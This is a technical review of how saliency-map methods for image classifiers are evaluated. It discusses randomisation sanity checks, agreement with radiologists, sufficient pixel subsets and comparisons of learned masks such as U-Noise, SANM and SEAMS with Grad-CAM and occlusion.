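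A row of pixels can show this. Suppose the brightness is 2 on the left and 5 on the right, and the filter has the arbitrary weights 3, −4 and 2. In the flat areas the results are 2 and 5, both positive, so each gradient is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. At the first bright pixel the result is 3 × 2 − 4 × 5 + 2 × 5 = −4, which is set to zero because it is negative. The gradients around the step are then −2, 5 and −1, so the map marks the edge even though the filter has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

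People recognise objects by their outlines, which is probably why maps that highlight edges are so persuasive. A viewer who already thinks that the beak identifies the bird will see the edge of the beak in the map and take it for the network's reason. Even a method that passes the test of randomising the network's weights can invite this mistake. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that SmoothGrad's maps change enough to pass, but with random weights they look something like the output of a noisy edge detector.

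### What the randomisation test can prove

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a sound method fail a sanity check. On an MNIST picture, a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, but a correct map of an untrained network might too, because the picture contains nothing else. Most ImageNet photographs have a milder form of this problem because they show one object near the middle.

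One study used tasks in which the correct map is known. In one task, each picture contains objects from two groups of classes, such as an espresso from the first and a baboon from the second, and the label depends only on the first group. For a network fine-tuned on this task, Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso, but for an untrained network it highlighted both halves of the picture. It also gave clearly different maps on two tasks made from digits. So Guided Backprop depends on the model in at least some cases.

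However, their criterion is lenient, because it averages the change in the map over every task that the image could have come from. In one experiment the tasks are ordinary digit recognition and spotting digits with the lower half missing, and both are equally likely. A complete digit appears in every picture of the first task but in only half the pictures of the second, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If the maps don't change at all on the first task and change by an amount $d$ on the second, the average is

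$$\frac{2}{3} \times 0 + \frac{1}{3} \times d = \frac{d}{3}$$

which is above zero, so the method passes. Someone who wants to explain an ordinary digit classifier would still get the same map from a random network. Yona and Greenfeld themselves conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test also favours noisy maps. One common way to measure how far a map has changed is SSIM (structural similarity), which compares two pictures patch by patch. For patches with the same average, it reduces to

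$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Identical patches score 1. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so with variances of 0.04 and $C = 0.0009$ they score 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore pass almost perfectly.

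Gradient maps do well partly because they are noisy. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, and in Adebayo and colleagues' own SSIM curves for an ImageNet classifier, Grad-CAM is at the top with the two methods that failed. The researchers still passed Grad-CAM because its maps visibly changed and the change showed up in other measures.

Even a perfectly faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers have random weights. The lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of the image and weakly to others, and Binder and colleagues prove that strong responses usually continue to dominate. For example, a neuron with random weights might have two equally large groups of inputs, one ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total has about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding it. The chance rises to 25% if weak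 inputs outnumber strong ones a hundred to one.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should therefore hardly change in such a case.

They also compared the methods on a hiding test, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies. Guided Backprop did much better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it had ranked below them in the randomisation test. This isn't good evidence for Guided Backprop, because a map of edges would also do well. Blurring destroys the most detail in patches full of edges and barely changes a patch of plain sky. In ROAR, Guided Backprop did worse than a random ranking.

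Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to test whether the model affects the map at all. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) instead takes the low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but maps of pure noise would have shown as little similarity.

Learned masks need a different version of the randomisation test. Once trained, a generator like U-Noise's makes its maps without running the explained model, so randomising the model at that point doesn't change them. The tester has to randomise the model first and then train a new generator for it, a check that matters most when the generator is pretrained. If the new maps still centre on the pancreas, the organ's shape must come from the generator or from the labels used to train it.

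### Agreement with radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared maps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM and occlusion, with outlines drawn by two radiologists. Other radiologists drew a second set of outlines to show how closely people agree. The maps came from networks that had learned to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, from labels alone.

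The study used two scores. Intersection over union is the area two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. The hit rate is the share of maps whose highest-scoring pixel lies inside the reference outline. The main comparison used only X-rays in which the network had correctly detected the finding.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but in a 2022 revision of the study, its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% worse than the radiologists' (95% interval 18.1 to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The gap varied widely between findings. Overlap was 76.2% worse for lung lesions but 56.1% better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The largest gaps were for small findings and those with complicated shapes.

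The most puzzling result is for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The network detected them almost perfectly, scoring 0.969 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the overlap was only 0.163 and the hit rate 0.357.

Grad-CAM's coarseness could account for much of this. Suppose a tube is 8 pixels wide and each Grad-CAM cell covers a block of 32 by 32. If the map marks exactly the cells that the tube runs straight through, the overlap is 8/32 = 0.25. The centre of a marked cell would also lie on the tube only about a quarter of the time. But the network may not rely on the tube. It could have learned that patients with tubes are often X-rayed lying down. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network or the map is at fault.

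A map can closely overlap the object in an image without showing what the classifier used. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in photographs when dermatologists already suspected cancer. A faithful map for this classifier would mark the ruler and not overlap the lesion at all. A map that marks the dark spot in the middle of every photograph would overlap the lesion very well, and would do so equally well for a network with random weights.

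Overlap with the object therefore measures plausibility. It measures faithfulness only when researchers already know what the network relies on, as Yona and Greenfeld did with their espresso and baboon pictures. With a diagnostic network, researchers are usually still trying to find that out.

Medical papers often overlook this. *LungCraft*, a paper on diagnosing lung cancer, reports that Grad-CAM highlights areas inside the annotated tumour boxes and concludes that the model correctly identifies the relevant areas. *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on classifying chest X-rays, more cautiously describes Grad-CAM as coarse localisation. Clinicians who reviewed 100 of its maps gave them an average plausibility of 4.39 out of 5, but saw signs in 9% of them that the network had responded to image artefacts.

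That 9% is probably the most useful number in the review, because researchers can test it by covering the artefact and checking whether the diagnosis changes. The average of 4.39 is harder to interpret without a comparison. If the same clinicians had also given a 4 to maps from a network with random weights, without knowing where the maps came from, the rating would be weak evidence about the trained network. The network also classified all 100 X-rays correctly, so the review doesn't cover the errors that a map is often meant to explain.

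### Do maps help people?

Ratings like these, or the radiologists' ranking of REAL-X, don't show whether a map helps anyone predict or debug a model. To test this directly, researchers could give one group of people the images and the network's answers, and give a second group the saliency maps as well. Both groups would then predict the network's answers on new images or look for a planted fault. Adding a third group with maps from a random network would show whether any benefit depends on what the maps contain.

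Selvaraju and colleagues found a real bias in the training data of their doctor and nurse classifier by looking at its maps. This is encouraging, but it is one example without a comparison group, and counting the men and women in each class would have revealed the same bias.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., 2026) points out that user studies are expensive and often specific to one task. It also argues that there is a more basic problem, because researchers have not agreed on the question a map should answer. "Why husky?", "Why dog?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" need different maps, but most evaluations test only the first kind.

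One of their new scores hides the marked pixels in steps of 10% and tracks the difference between two class probabilities. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.7 for "husky" and 0.2 for "shih-tzu", and two maps have these invented effects:

| Hidden area | Husky | Shih-tzu | Shih-tzu minus husky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| Whole dog | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
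| Eyes and fur markings | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

An ordinary deletion test ranks the map that marks the whole dog above the map of the eyes and markings, because hiding the whole dog lowers the probability of "husky" further. The contrastive score reverses that ranking, which is right if the question is what separates the two breeds. The map of the whole dog may well look more convincing because it covers the animal neatly, but it doesn't show what separates the breeds.

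Elisha and colleagues use black as the fill, which has the drawbacks of any constant colour. They report the same trends with blur, noise and several other fills. Their scores measure how well a map answers a particular question about the model, but don't measure whether people understand the answer.

### Five per cent of the pixels

Carter and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which pixels that look meaningless preserve the network's answer. They used sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep the class probability above a chosen threshold when the average colour replaces all other pixels.

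The search starts with the whole image. It tries hiding each pixel in turn, permanently hides the one that lowers the probability least, and repeats this until every pixel is hidden. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the probability reaches the threshold. The result is called "minimal", but a smaller set may exist, because a search that hides one pixel at a time can miss a better combination.

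CIFAR-10 images have 32 by 32 pixels, so the full search takes 1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1 = 524,800 passes, or 30 to 60 seconds per image. With a threshold of 99%, the average subset contained just 22 to 26 pixels, depending on the network. Carter and colleagues then kept the 5% of pixels that lasted longest in the search, about 51 per image, and measured accuracy:

| Network | Whole images | Chosen 5% | Random 5% |
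|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

Hiding 95% of the image lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and probably no readable saliency map could match that. The networks' average confidence was slightly higher with only the chosen pixels than with the whole image.

People struggled to recognise the same kind of picture. Four volunteers classified 100 images, first with 5% of the pixels visible, then 30% and then 50%. Their average accuracy was 19.2%, 40.0% and 68.2%, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people who see whole images. With 5% of pixels visible, the small gain over guessing probably came from colour, since blue suggests sky or water, and therefore a plane, bird or ship.

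For ImageNet, the full search would take about four billion passes per image. Carter and colleagues used a faster version that computes a gradient for all the pixels at once and hides 100 of them in each round. With only the chosen 10% of pixels visible, the accuracy of Inception v3 fell from 77.2% to 73.9%, while that of ResNet-50 fell much further, from 76.1% to 45.1%.

Many of the pixels that were sufficient for Inception v3 lay along the borders of the photographs. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

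Their checks on CIFAR-10 weaken that conclusion. The faster search also favoured border pixels there, while the full search generally did not. The full search did find a cluster of pixels along the bottom border for ResNet20, but it came from the way the software broke ties. With random tie-breaking, the pixels moved towards the centre. The researchers confirmed on the network that the ImageNet border pixels are sufficient, but the position of those pixels may still depend as much on the search as on the network.

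### Does the network use those pixels?

Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network classifies an image confidently from patterns that mean nothing to people. They believe these patterns are real regularities of the dataset, because new networks trained only on the pixels that make up the patterns were about as accurate as networks trained on whole images.

Their results for the new networks suggest another explanation. Each row of this table uses the pixels that one trained network's search had chosen:

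| Pixels chosen for | That network's own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Accuracy depends far more on which network the pixels were chosen for than on which network was trained on them. A new ResNet20 trained on the pixels chosen for ResNet18 reached 94.9%, although a ResNet20 trained on whole images reaches only 92.5%. The search kept pixels that supported ResNet18's prediction from the whole image, so the choice of pixels reveals that prediction, and the new network can learn to use it. This probably explains the higher accuracy, since 5% of an image is unlikely to show more of the object than the whole image does.

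This is leakage, as in ROAR. As a precaution, Carter and colleagues ran the search for the predicted class instead of the true one. That protects only the images that the first network misclassified, which were about 5% of the total.

Random pixels give cleaner evidence because their positions reveal nothing about the image. New networks trained on a random 5% of each CIFAR-10 image reached 50 to 54% accuracy, and a new Inception v3 trained on a random 10% of each ImageNet photograph reached 64.5%, compared with 71.4% for chosen pixels. These results agree with Hooker and colleagues' finding that sparse pixels can hold much of the evidence, but they don't show that a network trained on whole images uses the pixels the search found.

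The search may instead exploit how the network behaves on images unlike any in its training set. The original networks did no better than guessing when given a random 5% of the pixels, so they cannot handle nearly blank images. There are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and the search tries half a million times to find one that keeps the probability high. Fong and Vedaldi's unconstrained masks similarly produced meaningless swirls.

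The chosen pixels also transferred poorly to other networks. One ResNet18 classified its own pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same pixels, a second ResNet18 with different starting weights reached 25.8%, a VGG16 27.5% and a ResNet20 29.2%. If the pixels contained evidence that any good classifier should recognise, a network with the same architecture and training data should do better. Carter and colleagues reply that each network has learned to rely on different patterns, which the data also allow.

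Their best evidence that the subsets matter in practice comes from misclassified images. These had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified images at every threshold, even though the networks were less confident about them. Lower confidence should normally make it harder to hide pixels and stay above the threshold. So something about the subsets is linked to how the network handles whole images, although unusual images may simply contain more patterns for the search to exploit.

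Carter and colleagues also trained networks with a random 20% of each image's pixels missing. The subsets grew, and ResNet20's accuracy on corrupted images rose from 69.4% to 75.5%. The researchers suspect that the missing pixels disrupted the meaningless patterns. But these networks had also been trained on incomplete images, so the result fits both explanations.

The experiments show that the chosen pixels are sufficient when the rest of the image is blank, but not that the network depends on them when the whole image is visible. A more informative experiment would be to train a network on images with 0 to 99% of their pixels missing, then repeat the search on it. If the search still found tiny, meaningless subsets, unfamiliar inputs could no longer be the reason.

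Researchers could also test the chosen pixels in whole pictures, by copying them from a picture of a cat into the same positions in a picture of a truck. In a second copy of the truck picture, they would insert an equal number of random pixels from the cat picture. If the chosen pixels are strong evidence for "cat" in ordinary circumstances, they should raise the model's probability for "cat" much more than the random ones do.

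Until such tests exist, a nearly perfect retention score is weak evidence about how a network works on untouched images. The same doubt applies to the upper reference on a retention curve, which comes from the same kind of greedy search. If the reference scores well because of how the network responds to nearly blank images, a sensible map may fall far below it without being a bad explanation.

### Smooth masks and what people expect

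A smoothness penalty suppresses confusing patterns. It also makes masks readable, but it does so by building in the assumption that evidence comes in compact regions.

Suppose a mask for a CIFAR-10 image can only show or hide blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. The image has 64 such blocks, so showing about 5% of it means choosing three. That leaves 41,664 possible masks, compared with more than $10^{86}$ when pixels are chosen individually, so there is hardly any way to build a peculiar pattern.

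The same restriction removes scattered evidence that the network might use. If 51 important pixels are spread at random over the image, they fall in about 35 of the 64 blocks, so a mask that showed them all would have to reveal more than half of the image. If the animal's face is also sufficient, the size penalty will favour a smaller mask that shows the face, and a viewer will conclude that the network recognises animals much as people do. The mask would correctly show that the face is sufficient, but it would give no sign of the scattered pixels.

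Carter and colleagues warn that methods biased towards human expectations can mislead people into thinking a model works as intended. They argue that if a model relies on nonsense, a faithful explanation should show the nonsense. This is correct in principle, but the least constrained mask isn't necessarily the most faithful, because its specks may come from the search.

Random shifts and crops during optimisation, as in SEAMS, also suppress fragile patterns, but they don't require the evidence to form one compact region. They introduce their own bias, because a network may depend on exact positions, but they don't assume anything about how the evidence looks to a person.

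Smoothness also affects a map's scores. Song and colleagues found that blurring a map usually improves its ROAR and ROAD results. But blurring can also make the map look less sensitive to the model in a randomisation test that uses SSIM.

Anyone who publishes a smooth mask should therefore also show masks made with a weaker and a stronger smoothness penalty, and report the model's performance on each. If the region stays on the animal's face as the penalty weakens, its position doesn't depend on the penalty. If it breaks up into specks that preserve the output just as well, the compact shape came from the penalty, and the specks need testing on whole images before anyone treats them as the real explanation.

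## Learned masks compared with Grad-CAM and occlusion sensitivity

Two maps of the same decision can look completely different without either being wrong, because the methods measure different things. For the photograph with two seals, suppose the last layer of a classifier has one feature map of four cells. Each seal produces a 4 in a different cell, the other two cells hold 0, and the score for "seal" is the highest of the four values.

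Covering either seal alone leaves the score at 4, so occlusion sensitivity marks neither. The smallest mask that preserves the score keeps one seal and hides the other. Grad-CAM marks both, because it multiplies the whole feature map by the average gradient. The gradients of the four cells add up to 1, whether the software assigns the full gradient to one seal or splits it between them, so the average is 0.25. Multiplying the feature map by 0.25 gives 1 at each seal.

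The maps agree more when the model needs two cues together. If the score for "doctor" multiplies the response to a white coat by the response to a stethoscope, covering either one brings the score close to zero. Occlusion therefore marks both, and a mask that preserves the score has to keep both. But the smallest mask that brings the score close to zero covers only one.

| Method | Either seal is enough | Coat and stethoscope both needed |
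|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one patch at a time | Neither | Both |
| Smallest mask that preserves the score | One | Both |
| Smallest mask that destroys the score | Both | One |
| Grad-CAM | Both | Both |

The occlusion map is correctly blank over the seals, since neither seal matters on its own, but it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier ignores seals.

Trędowicz and colleagues show the same difference in real photographs. A SEAMS mask keeps only one or a few of the strawberries in a basket, while DAVE, a gradient-based method for vision transformers, marks all of them. A SEAMS mask would therefore be a poor way to find every nodule that influenced a diagnosis.

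Maps also differ in whether they explain a particular class. Grad-CAM and occlusion usually track the score of one class, so a photograph of a dog and a cat has a separate map for each. SANM's generator makes its mask before the classifier predicts a class, so the mask is the same whichever class is predicted. Formby and colleagues think this is why their masks often include regions that the class-specific methods leave out. A fair comparison should allow for this, because a mask that keeps the cat isn't wrong just because the Grad-CAM map for "dog" leaves it out.

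Resolution is another source of disagreement, because a coarse map can look off target even if it marks the right area. *U-Noise* takes its Grad-CAM maps from the layer where the explained model has halved the slice's width and height four times. For a slice of 256 by 256 pixels, that layer has 16 by 16 cells, each covering 256 pixels. A pancreas of 80 pixels could fit inside one cell, and a map that marked exactly that cell would have a Dice coefficient with the organ of only 160/336, or 0.48.

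Some maps rank every pixel, while others only separate a useful set from the rest. Møller and colleagues compared their NEM-U masks with RELAX on four networks and two image collections, using two scores based on human-drawn boxes. Relevance mass is the share of a map's total value that lies inside the box. Relevance rank is the number of the map's top N pixels that lie inside the box, where N is the number of pixels in the box. In all eight comparisons, NEM-U scored higher on relevance mass and RELAX scored higher on relevance rank.

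For example, suppose an image has 1,000 pixels and the box covers 100 of them. A mask that marks 40 pixels, all inside the box, has a perfect relevance mass. Relevance rank uses the top 100 pixels, so the other 60 places go to tied pixels. If the software picks those at random, about four of them fall inside the box, and the score is 0.44. Møller and colleagues know of no measure that compares the two kinds of map fairly on location.

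### U-Noise on CT scans

The *U-Noise* paper compares its large generator with Grad-CAM and occlusion in a figure showing a few CT slices, which it says were selected at random. According to the paper, only the U-Noise map places the highest importance on the pancreas, and it isn't clear how to interpret the other two maps. The paper reports no scores for Grad-CAM or occlusion.

This is weak evidence that the noise mask is the better explanation. The generator learned from radiologists' outlines of the organ, so a plausible-looking map centred there is unsurprising. The paper also doesn't state whether the generator in the figure was pretrained on pancreas segmentation, which would make such a map even less surprising.

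The plotting method may add to the difference. For U-Noise, the paper plots only positive values of the generator's output before the sigmoid, the function that maps this output to the range from 0 to 1. A positive value there means that $B$ is above 0.5, so by the paper's definition these pixels receive the most noise and matter least. The paper presents the plotted pixels as the important ones, so the plotting code presumably reverses the sign first.

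Even with the sign reversed, plotting only positive values removes every pixel on the unimportant side of $B = 0.5$, which makes the map look cleaner. The plot also exaggerates differences among the important pixels. Reversed values of 2 and 6 correspond to $B = 0.12$ and $B = 0.002$, which give similar amounts of noise, but the second pixel appears three times as strong as the first.

For occlusion, the paper plots the Dice coefficient at each patch position. Dice is low where the patch worsens the model's output, so low values mark the important regions. Unless the figure reverses the scale, which the paper doesn't mention, a reader who takes high values to mean importance would read the map backwards.

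If the occlusion result isn't an artifact of the display, it would be interesting, because a patch of 15 by 15 pixels can completely cover a small pancreas. If the model depends on that tissue, covering it should make Dice drop sharply, and the organ should stand out in the map. If Dice stays high, the model can infer the organ from its surroundings, which a noise mask centred on the pancreas would not show.

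Scoring all three maps would have taken little time. Occlusion takes about 0.014 seconds per pass, and at that speed a 20-step retention curve on 500 slices takes a little over two minutes for each method. Making the occlusion maps for those slices would take 28 hours, but making them for 50 slices would take under three hours and still allow a first comparison.

### When a trained generator saves time

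U-Noise's strongest result is its speed. Its large generator takes 0.0031 seconds per slice on an NVIDIA 2070 Super, compared with 0.046 for Grad-CAM and 201.37 for occlusion. But the generator first needs 4 hours, 56 minutes and 30 seconds of training, or 17,790 seconds. Dividing that by the time saved per slice gives the number of slices at which training pays off. Against occlusion, for example, it is

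$$\frac{17{,}790}{201.37 - 0.0031} \approx 88$$

| Alternative | Seconds per slice | Slices before the generator saves time |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, stride of 2 pixels | 201.37 | 88 |
| Occlusion, patches side by side | 4.0 (estimate) | 4,500 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.046 | 415,000 |

The estimate in the second row assumes 289 passes at the same time per pass. It shows that much of U-Noise's speed advantage over occlusion comes from occlusion's small stride, although the faster occlusion map would be much coarser.

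Speed is not a reason to choose U-Noise over Grad-CAM. At 100 slices per scan, a hospital would have to explain 4,150 scans before the generator saved any time, and the count would restart whenever the hospital replaced its segmentation model. Training three generators to check whether their maps agree would raise the break-even point to about 265 slices against occlusion and 1.2 million against Grad-CAM.

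Like SEAMS, other methods that optimise a mask for each image are slow. In one benchmark, Trędowicz and colleagues measured 49.4 seconds per image for SEAMS, 40.4 for Extremal Perturbations (the fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues) and 21.7 for iGOS++. DAVE and Integrated Gradients took 1.1 and 1.2 seconds.

Timings from different papers are hard to combine. Møller and colleagues measured 0.072 seconds for Integrated Gradients, one-seventeenth of the time reported in the SEAMS benchmark. They used a faster graphics card and different networks, and may also have used a different number of steps.

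### SANM against occlusion

Formby and colleagues compared SANM's masks with occlusion maps on 500 ImageNet images, adding or removing pixels in 50 equal steps and filling hidden pixels with noise matched to each image:

| Map | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SANM | 57.46 | 16.01 |
| Occlusion | 57.20 | 18.66 |

The paper gives no confidence intervals. If the difference between the two maps' scores varied from image to image with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error over 500 images would be $15/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.67$. SANM's lead of 0.26 points on insertion could then easily be due to chance, while its lead of 2.65 points on deletion would be about four standard errors.

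Occlusion did better on both tests until about 20% of the pixels had changed, after which SANM did better. On insertion, occlusion led again after about 60%. Its early lead makes sense because it directly measures which single patch matters most. SANM's masks are meant to be nearly black and white, which gives many of the top pixels almost the same value and leaves little basis for ranking them. In the middle of the curve, the score depends on the combined effect of many pixels, which occlusion never measures.

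SANM also had an advantage because its classifier was trained on noise-filled images with these masks, but not on the shapes that occlusion maps leave visible. A near tie on insertion is therefore not a strong result for the mask. Formby and colleagues also don't report the size or stride of the occlusion window, so a better occlusion map may have been possible.

The insertion curve for SANM rose slightly again as the last 20% of pixels were inserted. In the examples Formby and colleagues examined, these pixels often traced the outlines of the main objects, and the rise usually occurred when the classifier's prediction was wrong. They suggest that the classifier was reacting to the boundary between object and background being completed. If so, the pixels with the lowest mask values are not always the least important.

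SANM was compared with Grad-CAM only by eye. In the medical images, SANM's masks had sharper structure but were often less localised. In lung CT and brain MRI scans, the masks also excluded some areas that the other methods marked. Grad-CAM wasn't scored, so we can't tell from the pictures whether the masks missed evidence or the other maps marked too much.

### SEAMS against gradient methods and other masks

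The SEAMS benchmark is larger and more careful, but it does not include Grad-CAM or occlusion. The table shows some of Trędowicz and colleagues' results for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 with ROAD's neighbour fill, as average class probabilities in per cent. The last two columns average over the whole curve, from 10% to 90% of pixels hidden.

| Method | Top 10% visible | Top 20% visible | Least important hidden first | Most important hidden first (lower is better) |
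|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 56.4 | 70.7 | 76.7 | 64.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.0 | 75.3 | 83.1 | 51.2 |
| iGOS++ | 42.8 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 27.4 |
| LeGrad (for transformers) | 26.0 | 53.4 | 71.3 | 23.2 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 23.7 | 47.7 | 70.4 | 44.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 14.3 | 38.8 | 65.8 | 52.7 |

SEAMS is clearly best only when a small part of the image stays visible. Its lead over the best rival shrinks from 17.8 points with 10% visible to 4.9 with 20%, and Integrated Gradients scores best over the whole curve. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that with SEAMS, the class probability reaches that of the untouched image when about 20% of the pixels are visible, and then stays level. Integrated Gradients gives negative scores to evidence against the class, so hiding its lowest-ranked pixels can raise the probability above the original.

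The last column tests which pixels are necessary. SEAMS does much worse than LeGrad and iGOS++ on this test, as expected, because its mask only has to keep enough evidence for the prediction.

The neighbour fill strongly favours scattered masks, so the low score of Extremal Perturbations doesn't necessarily mean that its masks keep the wrong pixels. On a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, keeping a random 10% of pixels gave an average class probability of 51.6%, while keeping a solid central box of the same area gave 13.5%. SEAMS scored 58.8% on that model, only about seven points more than the random pixels.

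The choice of fill also affects how the smooth masks compare with Integrated Gradients. With a constant fill and the least important pixels hidden first, Extremal Perturbations had a larger area than Integrated Gradients, 55.7 to 54.0. With the neighbour fill, its area was smaller, 70.4 to 83.1. Compact masks leave few visible pixels nearby for the fill to use, so the 23.7% figure reflects their shape as well as their choice of pixels.

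The same bias may help explain why SEAMS's score with 10% of pixels visible fell from 79.6% after 200 optimisation steps to 73.1% after 500. If the sparser masks from longer runs are also more compact, the neighbour fill would restore less of the image. With a constant fill, the area under the retention curve rose from 64.9 after 50 steps to 68.5 after 200 and was still 68.3 after 500, so longer runs did not make the masks worse in general.

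The correlation between SEAMS masks for class probabilities was about 0.84 across seeds but only 0.27 between ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. In a separate check on 100 images, the correlation between masks for a trained network and for the same network with random weights was 0.28. Masks for two networks that both recognise the object can therefore be about as weakly correlated as masks for a trained and an untrained network. The marked areas overlapped more between the two trained networks, with an intersection over union of 0.13, than between the trained network and its random-weight version, with 0.04.

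Despite this disagreement, the masks for one network contain evidence that the other can use. With the top 10% of pixels from the ViT-S/16 masks visible, ConvNeXt-Tiny gave the right class an average probability of 53.6%, compared with 43.9% for random pixels and 28.1% for Integrated Gradients. An image can contain several regions that are each sufficient to identify the class, so two masks can have a low correlation without either being wrong.

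The ranking of methods also changes with the network. When Trędowicz and colleagues tested ten methods on ViT-B/16 with a constant fill, SmoothGrad came last with an area of 40.2, compared with 68.1 for SEAMS. When they tested a ConvNeXt network on photographs of premature infants' retinas, SEAMS came first with 65.9 and SmoothGrad second with 62.8, but the difference was not statistically significant. A method's success on photographs of animals with a vision transformer is therefore a poor guide to its performance on medical images with a convolutional network.

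### Methods made for segmentation

*Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (2020) introduced Seg-Grad-CAM, which adapts Grad-CAM by computing the gradient of the class scores summed over a chosen set of pixels. The set can be a single pixel, part of an organ or everything the model labelled "pancreas".

The choice of layer affects what the map shows. *Gastro-Intestinal Tract Segmentation Using an Explainable 3D Unet* (2023) describes Seg-Grad-CAM maps for a U-Net that had learned to segment street scenes. Maps from early layers showed edges. At the bottleneck, where the grid is coarsest, the map for "sky" marked trees, which suggests that the network uses trees as context for identifying sky.

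*Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) points out that Grad-CAM can highlight regions that don't contribute to the prediction, and that Seg-Grad-CAM inherits this fault. In the toy Grad-CAM example, the first feature map held 4, 0, 2, 0 and its gradients were 2, 0, 0, 0. Averaging the gradients gives the third cell a positive weight even though its gradient is zero. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient gives 8, 0, 0, 0, which marks only the first cell.

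*Seg-XRes-CAM* lets the user choose between these extremes. It takes the average or maximum of the gradients within each window, then multiplies it by the feature map. Every location keeps its own gradient if the window is one cell, while an averaging window as large as the map gives the same result as Seg-Grad-CAM.

The paper compares Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-XRes-CAM with RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the Dice coefficient of the chosen region. In four example images, Seg-XRes-CAM's maps looked more like RISE's than Seg-Grad-CAM's did. This is encouraging because RISE directly measures the effect of hiding pixels, but the similarity was judged by eye. RISE needed 2,000 passes per map, while the two gradient methods each need one forward and one backward pass.

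*Seg-XRes-CAM* also includes a small hiding test. It keeps the parts of an image where the map exceeds 0.2 and reports the share of the image that remains visible and the Dice coefficient for the chosen region. On the sample images, maps that used the maximum kept more of the image and had higher Dice than maps that used averaging, which sometimes failed completely. A larger visible area would usually raise Dice anyway, so these examples don't show that the maximum chooses better pixels. Testing that would require comparing maps with the same share of the image visible.

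#### Masks that look for context

Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, had already applied learned masks to segmentation two years before U-Noise. Their method optimises a mask $M$ for one image and one region $R$, with the loss

$$\lambda\|M\|_1 + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\max\big(f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde{x}),\,0\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\tilde{x}$ is the partly hidden one and $f_i$ is the model's score for the class at pixel $i$. The loss counts only decreases in the score at pixels inside $R$, so the mask explains the output in that region rather than the whole output.

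In another version, the object always stays visible and the mask can reveal only its surroundings. Suppose that hiding everything around a pancreas lowers the average probability of "pancreas" inside it from 0.90 to 0.50. An empty mask has a loss of 0.40. If revealing the edge of the liver adds 0.10 to the loss for mask size but restores the probability to 0.85, the total loss falls to 0.15, so the mask marks that edge. If hiding the surroundings doesn't lower the probability, the mask stays empty.

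This version suits one of U-Noise's stated aims, to find the organs that the model uses as context for locating the pancreas. U-Noise's own map mixes this context with the pancreas itself. The *U-Noise* paper criticizes earlier methods for working at low resolution and then enlarging the result. That is a drawback for fine borders, but a coarse mask can still show whether the model depends on the liver.

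In one photograph, a network labelled part of a cow as "horse", and the context mask marked the road. When Hoyer and colleagues removed the context, the network labelled the cow correctly. They think the network had learned to associate horses with roads. Removing the context supports this explanation better than the mask alone, because it shows that the surroundings caused the mistake.

They also built a test in which they knew what context was relevant. Each image contains a handwritten digit on a background with one texture in the upper half and another in the lower half. In some training sets, a particular texture appears only with a particular digit. To check that the network had learned to rely on that texture, they tested it on images where every texture was equally likely with every digit. If the network relies on the texture, it should segment that digit less well on these images.

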